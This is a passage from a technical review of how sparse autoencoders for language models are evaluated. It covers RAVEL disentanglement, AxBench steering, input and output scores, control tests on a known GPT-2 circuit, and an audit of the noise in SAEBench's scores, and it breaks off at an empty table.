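Huang and colleagues tested these methods on Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. The table gives each method's Disentangle score, averaged over the five entity types.

| Method | What it swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | The whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Directions of greatest variance, picked by a classifier | 39.5 | 39.1 |
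| SAE | Latents picked by a classifier | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Directions a linear probe needs to predict the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Binary mask | Neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task binary mask | Neurons | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | Learned directions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | Learned directions | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Huang and colleagues point out that scores rise with the amount of supervision. PCA and SAEs learn their directions without labels, and the four methods trained on the expected answers after a swap did best on new entities. The SAEs were also small by current standards. For each entity type, Huang and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on activations from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, whereas the SAEs in SAEBench were trained on 500 million tokens.

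No method cleanly separated country from language or latitude from longitude. When Huang and colleagues trained DAS on one attribute of either pair, swapping that attribute also changed the other, even with multi-task DAS. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs despite their different training objectives, so the entanglement is probably in Llama2 and not in the methods. Language and continent were separable. The standard example, in which Paris's country is changed to Japan but its language stays French, uses one of the hardest pairs in the dataset.

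Isolation scores also depend on the layer. For the country attribute, multi-task DAS scored about 0.5 in layer 8 and 0.8 in layer 16. So an SAE trained on an early layer might score badly because the model has not yet separated the attributes there.

### What would doing nothing score?

A score of 48.6 out of 100 sounds like moderate success, but an intervention that does nothing can score almost as much. Let p be the model's accuracy on the test prompts before any intervention, and s the share of pairs in which both entities have the same value for the swapped attribute. Doing nothing leaves the other attributes as they were, so Isolation is p. The model gives the source entity's value only when the two entities share it, so Cause is about sp. The score is therefore

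Disentangle = (sp + p) / 2 = p(1 + s) / 2

This is 50 per cent if the model answers everything correctly and the two entities always differ. Swapping everything should also score about 50, because Cause would be near 100 and Isolation near 0.

Huang and colleagues selected entities and prompts that Llama2-7B handled well. Its accuracy on them averaged 95.4 per cent, ranging from 94.3 to 97.1 per cent across the five entity types. If s is zero, doing nothing scores half that average, or 47.7. The assumption that s is zero seems about right. When Huang and colleagues used a binary mask to swap the size of physical objects, which has only four possible values, 98.0 per cent of the answers about other attributes stayed the same and Cause was 2.0. Cause would have been higher if many pairs had shared a size.

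So the SAE scores of 48.6 and 46.8 are about the same as the score for doing nothing. The scores for single attributes, given here for new entities, show why.

| Attribute swapped with the SAE | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| City: language | 5.0 | 91.8 | 48.4 |
| City: time zone | 13.6 | 91.1 | 52.4 |
| City: country | 70.0 | 40.4 | 55.2 |
| Verb: definition | 3.5 | 93.4 | 48.5 |
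| Verb: past tense | 87.3 | 15.4 | 51.4 |
| Occupation: duty | 4.0 | 68.9 | 36.5 |

Neither the language swap nor the past-tense swap separated the attributes, and both scored about 50. The language swap almost never changed the language, while the past-tense swap changed nearly everything about the verb. The swap for an occupation's duty was worse than doing nothing, because it damaged other answers without changing the duty.

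Much of the SAE's nine-point lead over PCA may come from swapping less of the activation. PCA usually did best when Huang and colleagues swapped as many components as they allowed, which came close to replacing the whole activation, and its scores are nearly the same as for full replacement. Full replacement scores 40 instead of 50 probably because the swap affects only the last token of the name. Later layers can still use the earlier tokens, so some answers may fit neither entity.

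Multi-task DAS did clearly better than doing nothing on some entity types, but not all. It scored 73.4 on new cities (Cause 57.1, Isolation 89.8) but only 49.5 on new verbs (Cause 8.8). Every verb in the dataset has its own past tense, so directions that encode the past tenses of the training verbs may not encode those of new verbs. Country is an easier attribute because new cities are usually in countries that appeared in training.

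### GPT-2 small and the cost of reconstruction

SAEs have a disadvantage in RAVEL that neurons and DAS do not. When the experimenter swaps nothing, using neurons or rotating into DAS's directions and back leaves the activation unchanged, but encoding and decoding it with an SAE still introduces reconstruction error. If the model answers only 60 per cent of the prompts correctly from the reconstruction, swapping no latents scores about 30 instead of 50. A low score can therefore mean either that the latents mix up the attributes or that the reconstruction has lost the facts altogether. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE with a larger reconstruction error is less faithful to the model.

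Chaudhary and Geiger measured this loss in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with four public SAEs. They tested only two attributes, country and continent. Because GPT-2 small answers few such questions correctly, they put five worked examples in each prompt. They kept only cities with single-token names for which the model gave the correct country and continent, which left forty. They then trained a binary mask for each SAE and one for neurons, and used DAS as an approximate upper bound.

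The table gives their results for country swaps in layer 1. The last column shows how many answers were right when the model used the reconstruction without a swap.

| Feature space | Country changed (%) | Continent kept (%) | Disentangle | Right after reconstruction alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 95 |
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 100 |
| Apollo SAE, second version | 86 | 33 | 59 | 1 |
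| Apollo SAE, first version | 84 | 24 | 54 | 67 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 56 |

Only the OpenAI SAE, a TopK design, matched the neurons, and in layer 5 it scored slightly below them. The other SAEs scored lower in both layers. With the Bloom SAE, reconstruction alone lost 44 per cent of the model's answers, so its score of 43 is weak evidence of whether its latents separate countries from continents.

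The figures for the second Apollo SAE are hard to reconcile. With its reconstruction, the model gave almost no correct answers, yet after a swap it gave the new country 86 per cent of the time. Both Apollo SAEs were also trained with a penalty on changes to the model's output. In layer 5, the second version's squared reconstruction error was nearly four times that of the OpenAI SAE, but the model still answered 84 per cent of the country prompts correctly, compared with 88 per cent. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to how many facts the SAE has lost.

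Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that SAEs struggle to compete with neurons. The neuron score may itself be no better than a trivial one, however. Their 1,600 country swaps correspond to every ordered pair of the 40 cities (40 × 40), so they include many pairs on the same continent and even each city paired with itself. If 26 of the cities were on one continent, 8 on another and 6 on a third, the share of pairs on the same continent would be

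(26² + 8² + 6²) / 40² = 776/1,600, or 48.5 per cent

Replacing the whole activation would then score about 74 on country swaps, because it changes the country every time and appears to keep the continent in 48.5 per cent of cases. Leaving the activation unchanged would score the same on continent swaps, because it keeps the country every time and appears to change the continent correctly in 48.5 per cent of cases.

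This distribution of cities is invented, but the neuron results fit it well. The mask swapped 89 per cent of the neurons to change the country and only 12 per cent to change the continent. Continent accuracy was 46 per cent for country swaps and 48 per cent for continent swaps, while country accuracy was 96 and 97 per cent. The OpenAI SAE had nearly the same pattern. If about half the pairs do share a continent, neither the neurons nor any of the SAEs separated the two attributes much, and only DAS did.

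### SAEBench's version on Gemma-2-2B

Karvonen and colleagues adapted RAVEL for SAEBench to test three attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and three of Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). They keep the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate. They choose latents with a multi-task binary mask instead of Huang and colleagues' classifier. They train the mask on 7,000 examples, half for Cause and half for Isolation, and test it on another 3,000. Evaluating an SAE takes about 45 minutes, compared with two minutes for TPP, because the language model has to run.

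The skyline, multi-task DAS with a mask, scores 0.87. In Chanin's runs, the Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents averaged 0.706. Its Cause score was 0.676, which implies an Isolation score of about 0.74. If doing nothing scores 0.5, this SAE gets (0.706 − 0.5)/(0.87 − 0.5), or 56 per cent, of the way to the skyline. The percentage would be lower if many pairs share a value, as they could for gender or continent. Karvonen and colleagues trained the skyline for ten passes through the data and the SAE masks for two, because the skyline has more parameters.

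This is much better than the SAEs did on Llama2-7B. The SAEs, the model and the attributes all differ, so it is hard to say why, but the new selection method probably helped. A classifier selects latents that predict the country, whereas the mask selects latents that change one of the model's answers without changing the others, which is what the test measures.

SAEBench's RAVEL also leaves out the reconstruction error, although SCR and TPP add it back. Karvonen and colleagues found that including it often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02 and lowered the Cause score too. This is probably because the error at "Paris" still contains some information about France, which works against the swap. But without the error, an SAE that reconstructs poorly can lose points for damaging the model's knowledge, as in GPT-2.

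This could help explain why RAVEL scores were best at an L0 above 400. SAEs with more active latents usually reconstruct better, so they lose fewer facts, and they also provide more latents for the mask to include. Better reconstruction can't fully explain why dense SAEs do well, since TPP adds the reconstruction error back and favours them even more strongly. Within the usual L0 range, Matryoshka SAEs had the best RAVEL scores and ReLU SAEs had the worst.

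SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used RAVEL's cities in *MIB*, a general benchmark for interpretability methods, to compare SAEs with neurons and DAS on models larger than GPT-2. They trained masks on neurons and on public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Half of the test prompts are about the swapped attribute and half are about another one, so a method that does nothing again scores about 50. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each method's best layer.

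| Model and method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 |
| Gemma-2-2B, neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SAE | 72 | 56 | 59 |
| Gemma-2-2B, whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, neurons | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SAE | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, whole activation | 62 | 53 | 57 |

SAE latents were no better than neurons overall, and for country on Gemma they did no better than swapping the whole activation. On Gemma, the average scores are 62 for the SAE, 65 for neurons and 74 for DAS, so the SAE gets about half the way from doing nothing to DAS. That fraction is close to the one from SAEBench, although the raw scores are lower. These results suggest that current SAEs separate the attributes somewhat but don't improve on neurons when the experimenter chooses both with the same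 kind of mask.

### What the model's own answers can show

A good RAVEL score is evidence that features are good in the behaviour-changing sense, since the language model has to output "Japan" for the country and still output "French" for the language. But the experimenter can get a good score without finding every latent that carries the country. Suppose ten latents at "Paris" each add 1 to the model's score for "France", and ten at "Tokyo" each add 1 to its score for "Japan". A mask that swaps only six of each leaves "Japan" ahead by 6 to 4, so the answer changes even though four of the latents for "France" remain. Karvonen and colleagues make this criticism of RAVEL when they argue for zero ablation. The problem is milder than with steering, because an interchange can't make a latent stronger than it was on the source prompt.

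A low score can reflect how the model works rather than a flaw in the SAE. If a model infers a city's continent from its country, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia. RAVEL counts this as a failure of Isolation, even if the SAE has perfect country latents. The DAS results show that GPT-2 small does keep country and continent in separable directions at the city's name. But this kind of inference could explain why country and language are hard to separate in Llama2, and Huang and colleagues describe such changes as seemingly unavoidable "ripple effects". They treat attribute pairs that are hard to separate as a finding about how the model organises its knowledge.

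### Facts the model already gets right

The expected answers combine two facts about the world, that Tokyo is in Japan and that people in Paris speak French. Experimenters drop or avoid items the model gets wrong. Mueller and colleagues drop every example where the model answers the base or source prompt incorrectly. This makes sense because a swap can't transfer a fact the model doesn't have, and Huang and colleagues want to explain how models succeed.

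But filtering removes the cases that could distinguish the model's concept from the world's. Suppose a model consistently answers that Bratislava is in Austria instead of Slovakia. If a set of latents carries the country as the model represents it, swapping their values for Bratislava into a prompt about Paris should make the model say "Austria". This would count as an error if scored against an atlas and a success if scored against the model's own answers. After filtering, the model's answers match the atlas for every remaining city, so RAVEL can't show whether the latents encode the actual country or the model's version of it. Mueller and colleagues note that a language model's concepts may not relate to the ones people use for the same task.

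One attribute in the dataset, the gender bias of an occupation, partly avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues check whether the model uses consistent pronouns for an occupation across several prompts, so the label describes the model's behaviour rather than a fact about the job. Experimenters could label each city's country in the same way and keep the cities that the model places in the wrong country.

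Filtering also limits how far the results generalise. The 40 cities kept for GPT-2 are about 1 per cent of the cities in RAVEL, and the 500 entities in SAEBench are those the model knows best. An SAE might represent well-known cities more cleanly than obscure ones, and the score would not reflect the difference.

### Which latents get the credit

RAVEL scores sets of latents rather than single latents. This is partly unavoidable, because an attribute has many values. The cities in the dataset are in 158 countries, and an SAE is more likely to have separate latents for "France" and "Japan" than one latent whose strength encodes every country. The "country" set then has to contain at least one latent for each country in the test. Changing Paris's country to Japan means turning the France latents off and the Japan latents on.

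Cause and Isolation also don't penalize the size of the set of latents. An SAE with one clean latent per country could score the same as an SAE that spreads each country over 30 latents, as long as the mask finds all of them. Some latents in the set might do nothing, or have side effects that others cancel out. SCR and TPP at least limit the experimenter to a fixed number of latents.

RAVEL also does not test what else activates the latents. A latent that is active on both Japanese cities and descriptions of car engines would be a poor match for "Japan", but it could work perfectly in a swap between Paris and Tokyo, because the test prompts do not mention engines. Sparse probing could penalise this latent if its negative examples included car engines.

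Another difficulty is that the mask is trained on the expected answers. With thousands of examples and tens of thousands of latents, training may produce a useful combination even if the individual latents mean little. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs with partly random, frozen components scored 0.73 on RAVEL and fully trained SAEs scored 0.72, which makes this concern more plausible. The Gemma and Llama results also show that the mask can work as well with neurons, which few researchers would call interpretable units.

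Some later papers describe the scores in stronger terms. *AdaptiveK* calls RAVEL a direct measure of how useful an SAE is for targeted knowledge editing, and says that some rival SAEs reach similar or higher scores only with an L0 above 1,000. But people editing a model's knowledge usually want a lasting change, and the swap lasts for one prompt and needs a source entity that already has the desired value. *C2R* (2026), which proposes a training method to reduce feature splitting and absorption, says that RAVEL determines whether specific latents "causally control individual attributes". Its SAEs scored about the same as ordinary ones, and *C2R* takes this as evidence that its method preserves a disentangled set of latents. The similar scores do suggest that a mask can still select a workable combination of latents, but the method could have changed what each latent does without changing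 the score.

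## Detection and steering scores for the same latents

To find out whether a latent that detects a concept also controls it, an experimenter has to measure both detection and effect on the same latent. Neither sparse probing nor RAVEL can answer this question. Most studies that measure both use steering to test the effect. The experimenter adds the latent's decoder direction to the model's activations while the model generates text, then checks whether the concept appears in that text.

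### Two tasks for each concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers of each. Its 500 concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept came with a latent that was supposed to represent it.

For the detection task, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, which were responses that included the concept. The negative examples were ordinary responses from the Gemma model, plus some harder ones in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense. Wu and colleagues combined the latent's activations on each text's tokens into one score and calculated the AUC from these scores.

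For the steering task, the model answered everyday instructions while the experimenters added the latent's decoder direction. A language model then judged from 0 to 2 how well the answer included the concept, how related it was to the instruction, and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is zero if any of its three parts is zero. A fluent, relevant answer that mentions baseball awkwardly gets 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 1.5. A good answer that never mentions baseball gets 0, and so does the word "baseball" repeated fifty times. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and tested the best strength on five other instructions.

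The table gives averages over the four layers. Difference-in-means takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the resulting direction for both tasks. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction to both detect and steer. Prompting means asking a language model whether the concept is present for detection, or telling Gemma to include it for steering.

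| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent with the best detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

To make the comparison with supervised methods fairer, Wu and colleagues also used those methods' 144 labelled examples per concept to choose the SAE latent that best detected each concept. This raised the detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The gap also appears outside SAEs, since the linear probe was nearly the best detector but steered worse than either choice of latent. Across the nine methods with both scores, the rank correlation between detection and steering is only 0.33, calculated from the published averages.

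A latent may score well on detection by responding to something other than the concept itself. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so the vocabulary of the generated texts is mostly enough to identify the concept. GPT-4o-mini also wrote all the positive training examples and Gemma all the negative ones, so a latent could score well during selection by responding to GPT-4o-mini's style. The harder negatives in the test set limit this problem, since GPT-4o-mini wrote those too. Still, some of the latents chosen for detection may have been responding to a correlate of the concept, which would help explain why they didn't steer towards the concept.

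The steering score also depends on what activates a latent, not only on how the latent changes the model's behaviour. Neuronpedia's descriptions are based on the texts that activate a latent, so a latent gets credit only if its effect matches those texts. A latent that reliably made the model write about the sea would score zero if it were described as "commas".

### Where detection and effect separate

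Whether latent i detects a concept depends on its encoder weights wᵢ and its bias bᵢ. Steering with strength α replaces x with

x + αdᵢ

which contains neither wᵢ nor bᵢ. What happens next depends on the decoder direction dᵢ and on how the later layers respond to it. SAE training connects wᵢ and dᵢ only through the reconstruction, and the usual loss has no term for the model's output.

The two vectors should differ even in a perfect SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, cite an argument from neuroimaging that the weights of a good detector need not resemble the signal it detects. Suppose concept A has the direction (1, 0) and concept B has the direction (0.6, 0.8). To detect A without responding to B, the weights must be at right angles to B's direction, and (1, −0.75) works:

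(1, −0.75) · (1, 0) = 1

(1, −0.75) · (0.6, 0.8) = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0

But steering with these weights adds 1.56 units of A and removes 0.94 units of B. Steering towards A alone requires adding (1, 0), which would make a worse detector because it also responds to B. This is probably part of why linear probes did so badly at steering.

An SAE avoids this problem because it has one vector for detecting and another for writing. A latent can still fail if later layers don't use its direction, or use it for something other than producing the concept. It can also fail if its decoder direction is right but the encoder never activates it.

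*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) demonstrates the encoder failure in a toy network. Bal, an independent researcher, trained the network to compress 32 features into 8 numbers. It represented 22 of the features well, in directions that Bal could read from its weights. He then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the feature's direction.

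The better SAE recovered all 22 features, but for two of them the matching latent never fired in 500 trials with the feature present, despite cosines above 0.999. In both cases the network had stored two features in opposite directions, f and −f, and the SAE had one latent for the pair. A latent with encoder weights f and no bias has an activation of 1 on the first feature and ReLU(−1) = 0 on the second, so zeroing it does nothing to the second feature. But forcing the latent to −1 adds −f, and the second feature appears in the output. Bal describes such features as impossible to monitor but possible to steer through the same latent.

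The example makes the mechanism clear, but it uses a value of −1, which the encoder can never produce, and a signed cosine would have rejected both matches. The audit's main figure is also misleading. According to the abstract, up to 77 per cent of the features that pass the 0.90 bar in a deliberately poor SAE have latents that never fire. But the 77 per cent is 17 of all 22 best matches, and only one of those 17 passed the bar. In a rerun the figure was 3 of 18. The rerun recovered 18 features with a setting that had earlier recovered about 11 per cent of them, so measurements of the poor SAE aren't stable. On GPT-2 small, Bal tested 83 concepts and found matching latents for seven, one of which never fired. The audit provides good evidence that the failure can happen, but almost none about how common it is in language models.

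### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues tried to measure the two roles of a latent separately. They started with the logit lens, which multiplies a direction inside the model by the output weights to see which tokens the direction promotes. For each latent, they took the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most.

The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score comes from an intervention. The experimenter gives the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and adds ten times the largest activation in the SAE to the latent. Let r and p be the rank and probability of whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest, and V the size of the vocabulary. Then

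P = (1 − r/V)p

output score = P after the intervention − P before it

For any likely token, r is tiny compared with V, so the score is roughly how much the probability of the best of the 20 tokens rises.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero. In the last third this pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Most latents had at least one score near zero, and a few scored high on both. Arad and colleagues call these few rare but don't give a percentage.

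In one of their examples, a latent in layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. In another, a latent in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an input score of 0 but an output score of 0.81. Steering with the "hair" latent at a suitable strength produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair.

The first latent does have an effect, and the second may match a concept. At high strength, the "primary" latent made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The output score misses this specific change in behaviour because it is based only on the tokens that the latent promotes directly. Even at medium strength, the model wrote about a teacher. Arad and colleagues class this as no steering effect, which seems harsh, although it is only one sampled sentence. The "hair" latent's input score of 0 means that it doesn't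 fire on the word "hair", but it could still match a good concept if it fires on "long, blonde".

Next-token prediction also makes the two scores differ. Text rarely repeats the same token in a row, so a latent that activates on a word is more useful if it promotes what usually follows that word. One of the few latents with two high scores fits this pattern. Its strongest promoted token is "contact", and steering with it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. The scores therefore show that what activates a latent is a poor guide to the words it promotes, but they show less about whether a latent can be good in both senses.

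### Is the latent badly chosen?

Steering may be weak because the experimenter picked the wrong latent, relied on a bad description, or steered too strongly or too weakly, rather than because the SAE is flawed. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor SAE results partly to the automatic descriptions, which lean towards single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

To test this, Arad and colleagues reran the AxBench steering task on Gemma-2-9B and dropped latents with low output scores.

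| Steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as published in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |

The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the published scores. Compared with their own unfiltered run, filtering raised the score by 86 per cent in layer 20 and by 21 per cent in layer 31. Most of the improvement in layer 31 came from rerunning the task with newly sampled instructions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge, before any filtering. A benchmark score that nearly triples through a rerun and filtering is not a very firm basis for deciding whether SAEs can steer.

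Filtering also changes which concepts are included in the average. The 0.470 is an average over only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, whereas ReFT-r1's 0.401 covers all 500. A fair comparison would score ReFT-r1 on the same reduced list. Filtering also doesn't help someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept whose latent has a low output score, unless another latent can be used for that concept.

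Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the descriptions with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on Stack Exchange. They ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from eleven of the site's forums. For each latent, they measured the share of tokens in each post on which it was active, and looked for the tag it predicted best. Their match score is a version of F1 that penalises false alarms heavily. For a tag on 1 per cent of posts, one false alarm lowers the score about as much as ten misses. They then dropped latents with an output score below 0.001 and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

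With these labels and a strength chosen for each latent, steering scores on several forums were about the same as AxBench's published scores for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but still below those for prompting. Performance fell only modestly when the output score was left out and detection alone determined which latents to keep. This surprised Jørgensen and Hansen, since a correlation with a tag doesn't guarantee any effect on the output.

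This result is hard to reconcile with AxBench, where choosing latents by detection didn't help at all. One difference is that Wu and colleagues needed a latent for every concept on their list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the 50 best matches and discard the rest. Another may be the kind of concept. A latent that is active throughout posts about baseball follows a topic, and text about baseball usually continues with more baseball, so what activates the latent is nearly the same as what it should promote. The two are different for a single word like "primary". If this is right, detecting a concept and promoting it differ much more for latents that follow individual words than for latents that follow topics, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

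The new pipeline had some advantages. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned two of its settings to raise the concept rating on one layer and seven of the forums, although the results broadly held on the layer they had set aside. Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because a label like "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than many Neuronpedia descriptions.

Strength is a less convincing explanation for the original AxBench result. Jørgensen and Hansen say that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept. They based each choice on only five instructions, though, so they could easily have picked a poor value for some concepts.

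There may also be no single right latent to choose. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, using the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer. Latents with directions similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that a concept had split into several latents and that the usual ranking had missed some of them.

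The objection is therefore largely right about AxBench. Much of the SAEs' low score came from the descriptions and the choice of latents, and a steering score always reflects the whole procedure. But even with better selection, a high detection score isn't enough to show that a latent will steer the model. In AxBench, the experimenters had labelled data and could choose the latent that best detected the concept, and that latent still didn't steer the model.

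### Control and interpretability in a known circuit

Before AxBench, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) introduced a test that depends on neither descriptions nor steering strength. It uses a task for which earlier researchers had worked out which parts of GPT-2 small do what. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Three attributes matter: the name that appears once (Mary), the name that appears twice (John), and which of them comes first.

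At each relevant place in the model, they built a supervised dictionary with one vector for every value of every attribute. The vector for "the single name is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where this is true, minus the average over all prompts. An activation is then approximately

x ≈ overall mean + u(single name) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

To change Mary to Anna, the experimenter subtracts the vector for Mary from the activation and adds the one for Anna. Makelov and colleagues checked how often such edits led to the same answer as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that contains Anna. Edits with supervised vectors did so more than 80 per cent of the time, so they can serve as a skyline for SAEs, as DAS does in RAVEL.

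The control test for SAEs ignores what the latents mean. Let x be the original activation and x′ the activation from the altered prompt. A search removes latents that are active on the first prompt and adds latents from the second, up to k in total, to make this distance as small as possible:

‖x − (sum of removed zᵢdᵢ) + (sum of added zᵢ′dᵢ) − x′‖

The search runs separately for each prompt, so the test doesn't penalize an SAE for representing "Mary" and "Anna" with different latents in different contexts. Each latent's value is also one that it had on a real prompt. Unlike RAVEL, the test counts how many latents had to change.

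The interpretability test uses F1 to measure how closely the prompts that activate a latent match the prompts that have a property such as "the single name is Mary" or "the single name is one of these ten". These properties describe the input, so the test measures concept matching.

Makelov and colleagues applied both tests to SAEs trained on ordinary web text and to SAEs trained only on prompts from this task. The two kinds had similar interpretable latents, many with high F1 scores, but differed in how well they could be used for control. With the task SAEs, up to six edits could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the single name. With the web-text SAEs, it often took 32 or more edits to have a clear effect. Most of the web-text SAEs had only 2 to 12 latents active on average web text, and the edits often removed nearly everything the SAE had contributed to the activation,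 which more or less amounts to swapping the whole activation.

The researchers also tried editing only latents with a high F1 score for the attribute they wanted to change, which tests detection and steering on the same latents. In the task SAEs, this worked almost as well as the unrestricted search. In the web-text SAEs, it again took many edits. So latents that matched the attributes gave usable control in only one kind of SAE, and the interpretability scores alone wouldn't have shown this difference.

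One cause may be what Makelov and colleagues call feature occlusion. In one attention head, the single name and the repeated name affect the answer about equally, but the vectors for the single name are slightly longer. The task SAEs learned many latents for single names and few for repeated names. When the researchers shrank the single-name part of the activations, more latents for repeated names appeared. One would expect this from a loss that rewards reconstruction, because a longer vector contributes more to the error regardless of its effect on the answer.

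The objection that the latents were badly chosen is much weaker against this test, because the search can use any active latent. It still partly applies, because the search looks for the activation closest to the target, which may not be the best edit for changing the answer. The SAEs were also early ones that the researchers hadn't tuned thoroughly, and the results come from one task in one small model. For the repeated name, leaving the activation unchanged often gave the same answer as fully replacing it, so there was little room to measure an edit's success.

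*SAGE* (2024) repeated the test on the same task using residual-stream SAEs with 32,000 and 128,000 latents. Even 16 edits barely changed the model's predictions when the target was the repeated name or the order of the names. Supervised dictionaries succeeded on more than 90 per cent of edits.

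## Checking the scores against known features and random baselines

SAEBench ranks SAEs even though the language model's true features are unknown. In a May 2026 preprint, Chanin audited six of its evaluations: the original sparse probing test, the newer sae-probes, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and automated interpretability. He repeated each evaluation on a fixed SAE, tracked the scores as SAEs trained, and compared some of the scores with the ground truth on artificial data. Chanin is a co-author of SAEBench, so he had no obvious interest in finding fault with it.

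### Five runs on one SAE

Chanin ran every evaluation five times on the Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Only the random seed changed, so any spread in the scores came from the evaluation. Karvonen and colleagues wanted SAEBench to be deterministic, but fixing the seed only makes the noise repeatable, because a different seed would give a different score.

From this spread, Chanin worked out how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before a researcher should believe that one is better. If s is the standard deviation over the five runs, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of s√2. For a 95 per cent test with s estimated from only five runs, the multiplier is 2.776:

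smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The table gives the results. Chanin does not list the last value for SCR at 20 latents or for TPP at 10 and 20, but they follow from his standard deviations.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
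| RAVEL, Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

With 20 latents, the number SAEBench uses for its main results, the smallest reliable difference on TPP is larger than the score itself. Averaging three runs of each SAE would lower it to about 2.3s by Chanin's formula (his text says 1.6s), or 0.036, which is still most of the score. Noise is less of a problem for SCR. Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical SAEs beat the others by 30 to 40 per cent on SCR and absorption. If that is a relative margin, it is at least 0.08 on an SCR score of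 0.263, well above the smallest reliable difference of 0.031.

RAVEL's Disentangle score had a standard deviation of only 0.001 across runs, although the two scores it averages, Cause and Isolation, had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. Runs with a higher Cause score must therefore have had a lower Isolation score, by almost the same amount. The trade-off probably differs between runs because the mask swaps more in some than in others.

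Chanin repeated the exercise on three other public SAEs, for Gemma-2-2B, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, and found much the same pattern. Chanin could run RAVEL only on the Gemma SAEs, because SAEBench's version has no data for the other models.

### Scores that fall during training

Chanin then trained four SAEs on the same layer for 1.5 billion tokens each. Two were Matryoshka SAEs and two used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per token instead of the exact number on every token. Each design had one SAE with 50 active latents and one with 100. He fitted a straight line to each SAE's scores from 100 million tokens onwards. The table shows how much the TPP score changed per billion tokens, by the number of latents zeroed.

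| SAE | 10 zeroed | 20 zeroed | 50 zeroed | 500 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
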